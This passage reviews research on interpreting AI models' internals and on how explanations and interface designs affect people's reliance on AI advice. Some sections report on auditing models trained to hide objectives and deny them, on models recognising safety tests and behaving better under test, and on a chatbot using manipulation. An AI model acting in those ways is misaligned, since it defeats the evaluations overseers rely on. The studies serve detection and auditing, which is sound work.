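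They also tested two ways of predicting the effect of removing a single feature. One used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change inside the model. The other used correlations between the feature and the output across prompts. Across four models, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, and correlations in 17–35%.

The second result is worse than guessing partly because Guo, Li and Chen counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The correlational method often predicted no change because it used only the end of the prompt, where many features were inactive. Gradients also became unreliable when the researchers changed a feature by a large amount.

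Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur together with errors but have not been shown to cause them. Persona vectors have stronger causal support. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can suppress a trait by subtracting its vector from the model's activations. But a vector that changes behaviour when added or subtracted can still be a poor predictor of how the chatbot will respond to a new prompt.

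### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can be correct about every feature it mentions and still omit most of what produced the output. Bouchacourt and Brison can measure how much their explanations omit, because their system ranks passages using the same features that appear in the explanations. One query was about which laboratory tests newborns taking oral retinoids need, and how often. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and a passage containing the answer 23rd. The acne passage scored high on the features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", but its value for "infant health" was zero.

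A physician who saw those four labels would understand at once what had gone wrong. However, the four features accounted for only 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the other passage's. The rest came from features the explanation did not show.

The completeness of an explanation is harder to measure when researchers build it with an autoencoder, which isn't part of the original model. The autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, and the part it loses may have affected the answer. Attribution graphs represent this missing part as "error" nodes, which nobody can interpret, and leave out many weak connections to keep the diagram readable. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published examples tend to come from that quarter.

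### When explanations change, and when they don't

An explanation should stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed, but persona scores do not always do so. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer prompts with the same meaning, and that the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A designer could therefore change her chatbot's predicted personality by shortening a sentence without changing its meaning.

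Sparse autoencoders can also be unstable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists their known faults. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and some concepts split across several features. Researchers may also get different features when they retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point. If a second autoencoder divided the same scans into different concepts, a hospital would have reason to doubt that the first set described how the model works.

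An explanation should also change when the model does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this with heat maps by gradually replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroyed what the network had learned, but some methods still produced nearly the same maps, while others produced different ones. The maps that barely changed mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they looked sensible. When the physician sees a heat map that outlines a mole's ragged border, it may therefore reflect the photograph and nothing the system has learned about melanoma. A method that passes the test may still be unfaithful, since its maps can depend on the weights but misrepresent their effect.

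### Asking the model about its internal states

A model's answer may be wrong when it is asked what is happening inside it, though asking is much easier than examining its mechanism. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

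In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a neural network is accurate but may only be repeating its training data. Third, the model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output. Fourth, it must have some internal representation of the state as its own, so saying "love" because something has activated the concept of love does not count. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly.

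To check the reports, Lindsey put a known concept into the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. For example, he recorded the activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference during an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But Lindsey warns that other details in their reports, such as the thought being "overly intense", may be invented.

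Openly available models show a similar ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3% of trials. Training a model to deny that it has thoughts may therefore hide some of this ability. The version of Gemma without training as an assistant claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that changing certain internal components altered whether a model reported a disturbance and where it said the disturbance was.

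### What the reports depend on

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these results do not establish introspection in a strong sense. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four openly available models often mistook these prompts for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that it came from inside.

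Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better, so a correct report didn't require access to the model's internal states.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how hard one of these tasks is. A model read nine sentences while the researchers disturbed its activations during one of them, then had to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, to identify it. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the main stage of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

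The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when all the model's weights were random. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that reports it correctly may be unable to report anything subtler. The model's success rate also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues disturbed a slightly later layer.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into models. The state changed how the models behaved, and a probe could still read it where the answer formed. The models could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials.

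*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* proposes comparing a model's reports with several controls at once, including trials with no injection, random disturbances of similar impact, a probe on the same activations, and an observer who sees only the model's text. If the observer does as well as the model, the model's reports are not evidence that it has access to its internal states.

Training may produce more useful reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe their features and to predict the effects of changing their activations and of removing parts of the input. On all three tasks, a model trained to explain itself did better than a different model trained to explain it. The last task is closest to what the physician needs. She could ask such a model whether it would still have called the spot malignant without her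 colleague's letter, then check by submitting the photograph alone.

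## Do explanations of internal mechanism improve people's reliance?

No published experiment appears to show that explaining a model's internal mechanism helps people follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers have instead measured how much people trust a model after seeing such an explanation, how closely people's impressions match the model's internal scores, and how often auditors find a fault planted in a model.

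### Designing a chatbot with its scores in view

Karny and colleagues tested their ring of personality scores on 80 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a system prompt for a chatbot meant to give emotional support in difficult times, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each of eight traits, and talked to it for ten minutes. They could go back and change the prompt. Forty-two participants saw the ring before chatting and again after each change. The others saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

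After the chat, people who had seen the ring trusted their chatbots more than those who had not (averages of 5.60 and 5.13 out of 7, p = .042). However, the change in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. The published statistics imply that the ring group already trusted their chatbots more before the ring appeared. That initial gap could easily be due to chance, but relative to the spread of the answers, it was nearly two thirds as large as the final gap. Trust after the chat was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons, and it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

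The ring had no measurable effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, ended up with chatbots that had similar scores, and were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. If the ring did raise trust, nothing about the chatbots justified the increase, because they were no different from the control group's by the researchers' own measure.

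Participants still liked the ring, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Karny and colleagues suggest that designing a supportive chatbot may have been too easy for the ring to make a difference, and that people may need more than one session to learn how to use it. One participant seems to have received a useful warning. They had asked for honesty, the ring indicated that the chatbot would not prioritize it, and the chatbot then gave false information. This may have been luck, since the hallucination score was the least accurate of the eight.

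Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged their chatbots on 11 of 15 measures, with the two ends of a trait counted as separate measures. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. But the researchers compared these predictions with the internal scores, not with anything the chatbots said. For example, if a designer rated her chatbot 9 on a scale from 0 (unempathetic) to 10 (empathetic), the researchers would convert her rating to 0.8. If the internal score were 0.5, they would count this as overestimating its empathy. But the internal score is relative to the most extreme prompts the researchers tried, which she had no way of knowing.

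People could tell which prompts would produce more of a trait, as their predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 measures (0.68 for empathy). Much of the "miscalibration" may come from people using the scale differently. Because they made these predictions before the ring appeared, the results can't show whether the ring would have improved their predictions.

### Showing the scores throughout a conversation

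Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, report better results from a display that changes as people talk. A chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation, so scores calculated from the system prompt may go out of date. The new display recalculates scores for empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness after every message. Below the ring, a chart tracks one trait over time, and a notice appears beside the message that caused the largest swing.

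The researchers recruited 246 people for two sessions. In each session, participants read a system prompt, rated the chatbot on the six traits from −10 to +10, talked to it for ten minutes and rated it again. Each participant talked to a helpful assistant in one session and an opinionated character willing to play any role in the other. Nobody saw scores in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed ring calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw the changing display.

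The outcome was "calibration error". If r₁ to r₆ are a person's ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and s₁ to s₆ are the internal scores, then:

error = √[((r₁ − s₁)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²) / 6]

Squaring the differences makes large mistakes count for more. Someone who is 0.2 off on each of the six traits has an error of 0.2, while someone who is exactly right on five traits and 1.2 off on the sixth has an error of 0.49, although both are off by a total of 1.2. Without a display, people's errors averaged between 0.6 and 0.7, or six to seven points on the scale they had used.

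The table compares the two groups who saw a display with the group who saw none. The effect size d is the difference in average error divided by the typical spread. Negative values mean people with a display had smaller errors.

| Ratings | Internal scores they were compared with | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Scores for the system prompt | −0.49 | < .001 |
| After the chat | Scores for the system prompt | −0.34 | .013 |
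| After the chat | Scores at the last message | −0.35 | .009 |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | −0.36 | .008 |

The last row is the main result. With a difference this large, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores were harder to predict.

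The changing display also did better than the fixed ring (d = −0.32, p = .037), but only when the researchers compared ratings with the average over the conversation. They explain that participants had to judge the whole conversation, but write elsewhere that they did not ask participants to assess any specific part of it. They also did not preregister their hypotheses, so the advantage of the changing display is less secure than the advantage of having any display.

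### Does the display match the chatbot's behaviour?

The outcome measures how closely participants agree with the same scores that the display shows. People who saw the ring show "unempathetic" for nine messages in a row could report this afterwards without understanding the chatbot any better. The control group had never seen the scores or learned what counted as a high one. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not copy an answer because they had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. This is a fair point about exact copying, but a rough memory of the ring would be enough to reduce the error.

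People could have copied their pre-chat ratings from the ring, which was beside the form. Exact copying would have brought their errors close to zero and made the difference in the first row of the table much larger. Many people evidently gave weight to their own reading of the prompt even though they could see the scores.

A more serious concern is that the scores may not describe what the chatbot did. In the researchers' tests, the scores closely followed the strength of each trait that a language model had written into test prompts (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits), and messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the expected direction. But the researchers did not compare the scores with independent ratings of the chatbot's replies to participants.

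Some of Karny and colleagues' results suggest that the two may differ. In the first session, people's errors grew after they talked to the chatbot, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. They conclude that reading a chatbot's replies does not help people understand its underlying behaviour. People may also have learned something true about the replies that the scores did not capture.

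One participant asked for advice on making friends and on getting work as an audiobook narrator. They decided to judge the replies for themselves, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The internal score was negative after every message, so Karny and colleagues count this person among the worst calibrated, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. Someone seeking support might reasonably care more about how the replies read than about a score calculated before the chatbot replied.

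Another participant saw a fixed ring that showed slight empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The internal score had fallen sharply when the conversation turned to personal finance, which agreed with the participant's reading of the text. The participant judged the chatbot correctly by disregarding an outdated display.

Karny and colleagues argue that a model may represent a tendency, such as flattering the user, that does not show in its text. If so, internal scores could reveal what readers would miss. To show this, researchers would need an independent sign of flattery, such as the model changing a correct answer when the user disagrees.

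Researchers have used more direct measures for other kinds of information. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings of a skin system with how well it had performed on the cases they saw. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a language model's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. The researchers could then check each prediction against the model's actual answer. In a similar test of the personality display, people would predict how the chatbot will respond to a new message.

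### Why the two studies differ

The two studies by Karny and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In the chatbot-design study, people rated the traits only before they saw the ring, so it could not improve their ratings, though it might have affected their trust, confidence and design choices. In the conversation study, people rated the traits with the ring beside them and again after the chat, and closer agreement with the scores counted as success. This difference in what was measured is probably the main reason the results differ.

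Other changes may have helped. The conversation study had three times as many participants, and the researchers could use the first session to adjust for how well each person did without a display. They told participants to pay attention to the chatbot's personality, dropped hallucination, and used a larger model whose scores fit the test prompts better.

The results for trust were mixed. In the conversation study, people without a display became more trusting (by 0.27 points) and more confident that they could predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points), while people with a display did not become significantly more confident. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and not the other does not establish that the groups differ. No one in either study had to decide whether to act on a chatbot's advice.

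### A dashboard for users and a tool for analysts

In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows what a chatbot's activations indicate about the person using it, such as their age, gender and education. Users can also change these internal assumptions. Karny and colleagues report that the dashboard improved users' ratings of the chatbot's transparency and of their experience with it.

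TalkTuner is easier to check than a personality display because users know their own age and can see immediately whether the model has it wrong. They can also change the model's assumption and ask again. If a patient gets different advice about chest pain when the chatbot assumes she is a man, she learns that its advice depends on the sex it assumes. But the chatbot may still give her wrong advice about her chest pain even if its assumptions about her are correct.

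Sparse autoencoders let analysts examine more than a fixed set of traits. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for examining a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, too many to read through, so the tool ranks them by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors. For example, an analyst can find which features are most often active when the model labels a technology article "business".

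Five doctoral students who studied how to interpret AI models explored the news model for 30 minutes each. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good", and found the rankings helpful. They also found features they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce. The tool showed only a few words around each place where a feature was active, so the students sometimes could not tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the article was mislabelled.

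Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students reached correct conclusions about the model, or whether they would have known better when to rely on it. The rankings could still help people who never see a feature. If an analyst found that the skin system often fails when a feature for fingernails is active, the clinic could test the system on photographs of nails and warn the physician in plain language.

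### When the decision is about the model

Explanations may help people more in judging a model than in judging an individual case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that a perfectly rational decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation she could work out from the case and the system's output. Real people may still benefit from it, because they cannot extract all the information in a case such as a photograph.

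The proof does not apply to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model she is examining. Two skin cancer classifiers might both label a photograph "malignant", one because of the spot's ragged edge and the other because of the ruler beside it. Their activations would differ, so the auditor could learn from an accurate internal explanation which feature the model relied on, which she couldn't learn from the photograph and label alone.

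Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then asked an auditor to say which was which. Three features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the information that an ideal auditor could use. But the actual auditor's accuracy did not measurably improve with one or two features, and it rose by two percentage points with three features and by four points with five. The auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so the experiment shows that useful information can go unused, but not how much of it people would use.

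In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of human investigators audit a language model for anything concerning. They had trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models (the automated graders developers use in training) would rate highly, even when users would not want it, but the teams did not know this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover it.

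The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The exercise suggests that more access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model and how much from reading its training data, because the same three teams could do both. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

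### Auditing with and without internal tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

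With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, including the beginnings of answers for the model to complete.

Internal tools helped less, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference when the model had learned the behaviour from examples. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% when it used a tool that pushed the model's activations in a direction associated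 with honesty.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use. The agent used the tool too rarely, could not separate useful clues from noise, or did not turn the clues into the right guess. Human auditors might do better or worse. The doctoral students who used Kerrigan and colleagues' tool also struggled with uninterpretable features, but nobody measured how much this would have hindered them in an audit.

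The results also depend on the models that researchers use as test cases. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, warn that training a hidden behaviour into a model can damage the model in other ways. Some published test models had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation, and models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked for them. Results from auditing such a model may not carry over to a working system.

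Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage. They tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. Its ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 models from another collection, the lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate how well the lens works. Other training methods leave obvious traces in the activations, which could make tools that examine model internals seem more effective than they are.

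They also built test models with faults that matter in medicine. One was more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, another chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI agent tried to discover each bias, and its success again varied with how natural and capable the test model was. A hospital that commissioned such an audit would need to check whether the auditor's tools had worked on models like its own. A bias that a model absorbs from ordinary medical data may be harder to find than one that researchers deliberately trained into it.

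### Internal evidence in release decisions

AI companies have begun to use evidence from inside their models when they assess them. One reason is that a model may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that bad behaviour became more common in some cases when it suppressed the internal representations associated with recognising a test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, also includes tests of this kind.

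Using internal evidence is sensible here because behaviour alone is ambiguous. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may be responding to signs that it is being tested. Changing its activations can help distinguish the two, but the result is not conclusive because suppressing a representation may disturb something else that affects the model's behaviour.

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research and treat internal analysis as one method among many. A company might release a model too readily if it found no internal sign of deception but its tools could not have detected one. Outsiders cannot easily judge this because they usually need the model's weights to repeat the analysis. A system card also does not show what the company would have decided without the internal evidence.

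Companies could also use internal evidence to check the reasons a model gives. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes comparing a model's displayed reasoning with evidence of its internal steps. But tracing every step of long reasoning takes a lot of computation, so a clinic could hardly do this for each patient.

### Internal explanations, rationales and documentation

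The table compares what the physician could receive. Its last row covers only experiments that measured what people did with advice, not how they felt about it.

| | Internal-mechanism explanation | Stated rationale | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Analysis of activations or weights | Text that a model generates | The developer's tests and records |
| Scope | One answer, or a general tendency of the model | Usually one answer | The whole system, or one type of case |
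| What she can check | Very little without access to the model | The facts and visible details it mentions, but not whether they led to the answer | Whether a warning applies to her patient, and the performance figures against her clinic's records |
| Expertise needed | Little to read a simple display, a great deal to judge its accuracy | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of the subject and some statistics |
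| Tested effect on reliance | None found in people | Often more acceptance of advice, with better choices in some tasks that let people check it | Little benefit from overall accuracy, some from accuracy on similar cases; whole documents untested |

Internal explanations have the best claim to describe what a model is doing, but they are the hardest for a physician to check. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could alter a display to show less sycophancy than it had measured. A hospital could not easily notice this, whereas if a company published a misleading model card, a hospital that kept good records might notice that the system performed worse than promised.

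A simple display can also hide how much expertise lies behind it. Anyone can see that one wedge of a ring is longer than another, but to judge how much weight to give it, a reader needs to know how the researchers validated the score, on which prompts and against what outcome. In the chatbot-design study, the hallucination wedge looked as authoritative as the empathy wedge, which was much more reliable.

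A model's stated rationales are easier to judge than explanations of its internal mechanism, but they can also mislead. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that an explanation helped people predict the model's next answer when it stated a criterion the model then applied. It was less useful when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer. An explanation of internal mechanism could fail in the same ways if it named a real feature that did not matter in the next case.

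Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. They argue that a general statement that a model is unreliable does not let a doctor verify anything about a particular patient, but may lead her to make better use of what she knows. By this argument, internal explanations might help a doctor even when she cannot check them. They would still have to be accurate, and someone with access to the model would have to check that for her.

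### The missing trial

No trial appears to have directly compared internal-mechanism explanations, stated rationales and documentation in high-stakes decisions. Such a trial would give doctors, judges or other professionals the same advice with one of the three, then count how often they followed right and wrong advice. Xu and colleagues came close with their dermatology experiments, but they compared rationales with heat maps and similar photographs, none of which describe a model's internal features.

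*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) is closer to professional practice. Crime analysts used an AI tool to help them judge whether offences were connected. The tool explained its predictions by showing which features of the crimes it had used. Eye-tracking showed that analysts paid attention to these features. They frequently checked the AI's suggestions with their usual method, a table comparing behaviour across crimes. This suggests that professionals want evidence they can assess with their own skills. However, the explanations were not drawn from the model's internals, and the study did not compare them with alternatives.

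A fair trial would also need a group that received a convincing but meaningless explanation. In a reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the difference could be due to chance. A ring of personality scores might also affect people merely by being there. Karny and colleagues cannot rule this out because neither of their studies included a ring with scrambled scores.

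The most promising thing to test in a trial is a case-specific warning, like the one Ma and colleagues derived from internal features to flag doubtful tumour outlines. Researchers could give some radiologists the real warnings, others the same number of warnings on randomly chosen scans, and a third group a plain statement of the kinds of scan on which the model often fails. If the real warnings led radiologists to correct more bad outlines without spoiling more good ones, evidence from inside the model would have improved their reliance, whether or not they understood where the warnings came from.

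## Which ways of presenting AI advice make people check it?

People follow wrong AI advice less often when a design makes them stop and think before accepting it. Most such designs also make them reject correct advice more often, so their decisions improve little or not at all. Nearly all the evidence comes from members of the public working online, not from professionals.

### Making people think first

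A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason about the decision. Long before AI advice, doctors used steps such as a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to exclude an alternative first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI.

They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. Some workers saw this advice immediately. Others received it in one of three ways:

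- They decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

These three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. It shows how often workers chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
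|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its advice immediately removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for workers with a forcing design. Forcing designs therefore reduced overreliance substantially, but workers who had them still did far worse on these meals than workers who had no AI.

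Forcing did not improve overall results because people did worse on meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the advice immediately and in about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

Buçinca and colleagues are less convincing when they report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, forcing designs did not significantly lower people's wish to use the system often (an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without) or their trust in it (3.72 and 3.91). People found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not find the task harder. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when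 it was wrong. This could mean that trusting people follow more wrong advice, whichever design they see.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often people removed the right ingredient by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, a small gap. The gap was clearer for the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, with gains of nine points and three.

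The researchers chose a nutrition task because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. In the dermatology study, physicians who made their own diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's diagnosis first. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 40 patients also adds up to 20 minutes a day, which a clinic may not have.

### Questions and warnings

In more recent designs, people answer a question about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people were given writing tasks and an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

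The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But users found the question about changing a step more helpful. Compared with the meal experiment, this is more direct evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to which design works.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether a warning works better when people must also respond in writing. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices. They followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the relevant moment. Requiring a written response as well had no detectable benefit, but each group had only 30 people, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

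The warning therefore achieved a large reduction with little effort. But the result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it does not show whether the warning would also have made people reject more good advice. The warnings also relied on a second model to screen the conversation for manipulation, and the researchers had not yet compared its output with human readers' judgements. The choices had no real consequences, so people had less reason to be careful than they would with their own money.

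### Caution without better judgement

A design can halve overreliance and still make decisions worse. In the earlier example, the physician saw an explanation and followed the skin system in 26 of the 34 cases where they disagreed. The system was right in 18 of those cases and wrong in 8. Suppose a forced delay makes her reject half of that advice at random. She avoids four of the system's errors but loses nine right answers, so her number of correct answers falls from 80 to 75. The delay is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

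Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether three designs did more than make people cautious. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment measured what each design added to deciding first. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o in one of four forms:

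- the recommended answer with an argument for it
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- the argument alone, so that people had to work out the answer it supported

The LSAT advice was right about half of the time. The table shows what people did when it differed from their first answer.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
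|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and argument | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People who saw highlighted words or had to work out the answer followed wrong advice significantly less often. They also followed correct advice less often, though that drop was not significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that the designs generally reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate.

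On the LSAT questions, only the reminder significantly improved the main measure, the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed (p = .04). That result would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons, and no design significantly improved the ratio for the jars. The reminder was identical for every answer, so it gave people no clue about which answers were wrong. If it helped, it must have done so by prompting people to check.

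The measure tends to reward caution. Someone who follows 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who follows 80% and 50% scores 1.6, even though the gap between the two rates is three times as wide for the second person. Bo and colleagues also counted keeping a wrong answer as good self-reliance when the advice was a different wrong answer. This must have happened often, because people were right only 36% of the time on their own. None of the designs changed final accuracy significantly compared with ordinary advice.

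The drawbacks varied more clearly than the benefits. The reminder took little extra time to read, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing it after a while. Highlighting took longer and made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Working out the answer took longest. For the jars, it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate, and it reduced how often they moved towards advice that was better than their own estimate from 91% to 67%. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

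On the LSAT questions, people's confidence also rose more after they had relied on the wrong source than after they had relied on the right one. A physician's certainty would therefore be a poor sign that she had checked enough.

### Evidence for several options

Tim Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that cognitive forcing makes people engage with an explanation, but that the explanation still covers only the option the machine chose. So someone who doubts the recommendation learns nothing useful about the alternatives.

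He proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the system offers evidence for and against several options without recommending one. If the physician suspects that the spot is either a melanoma or a harmless mole, the system would show which features of the photograph support each possibility and which count against it. She could also ask about a third diagnosis. She would have to reach the diagnosis herself, because the system wouldn't give her an answer she could accept without thinking.

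In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach. They reported that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when they received a recommendation, though underreliance rose slightly. Palod and colleagues, who showed people arguments for and against an answer, tested the same idea only partly because their participants still saw the AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues cite a related design in which people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed their disagreements with the system. This led to more appropriate reliance than conventional explanations did.

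The approach has a drawback when the system is better at the task than its user, as the skin system is. A physician who sees only evidence may weigh it badly and do worse than if she had always followed a recommendation. She also has to read about several diagnoses instead of one. The approach suits her best when she has the knowledge and time to weigh the evidence.

### Splitting the advice by source

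A system that combines several kinds of information could show what each kind suggests. The skin system, for instance, might give one verdict based on the photograph and another based on the patient's age and history. If the two conflicted, the physician would have a reason to look more closely.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people who saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the technical details followed correct advice more often than people who did not (74.7% vs. 69.8%), but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% vs. 41.9%). Both differences were statistically significant. Three quarters of the advice was correct, so in every 100 decisions, the separate verdicts added about 3.7 correct ones when the advice was correct and removed about 1.5 when it was wrong. The net gain of 2.2 was not statistically significant.

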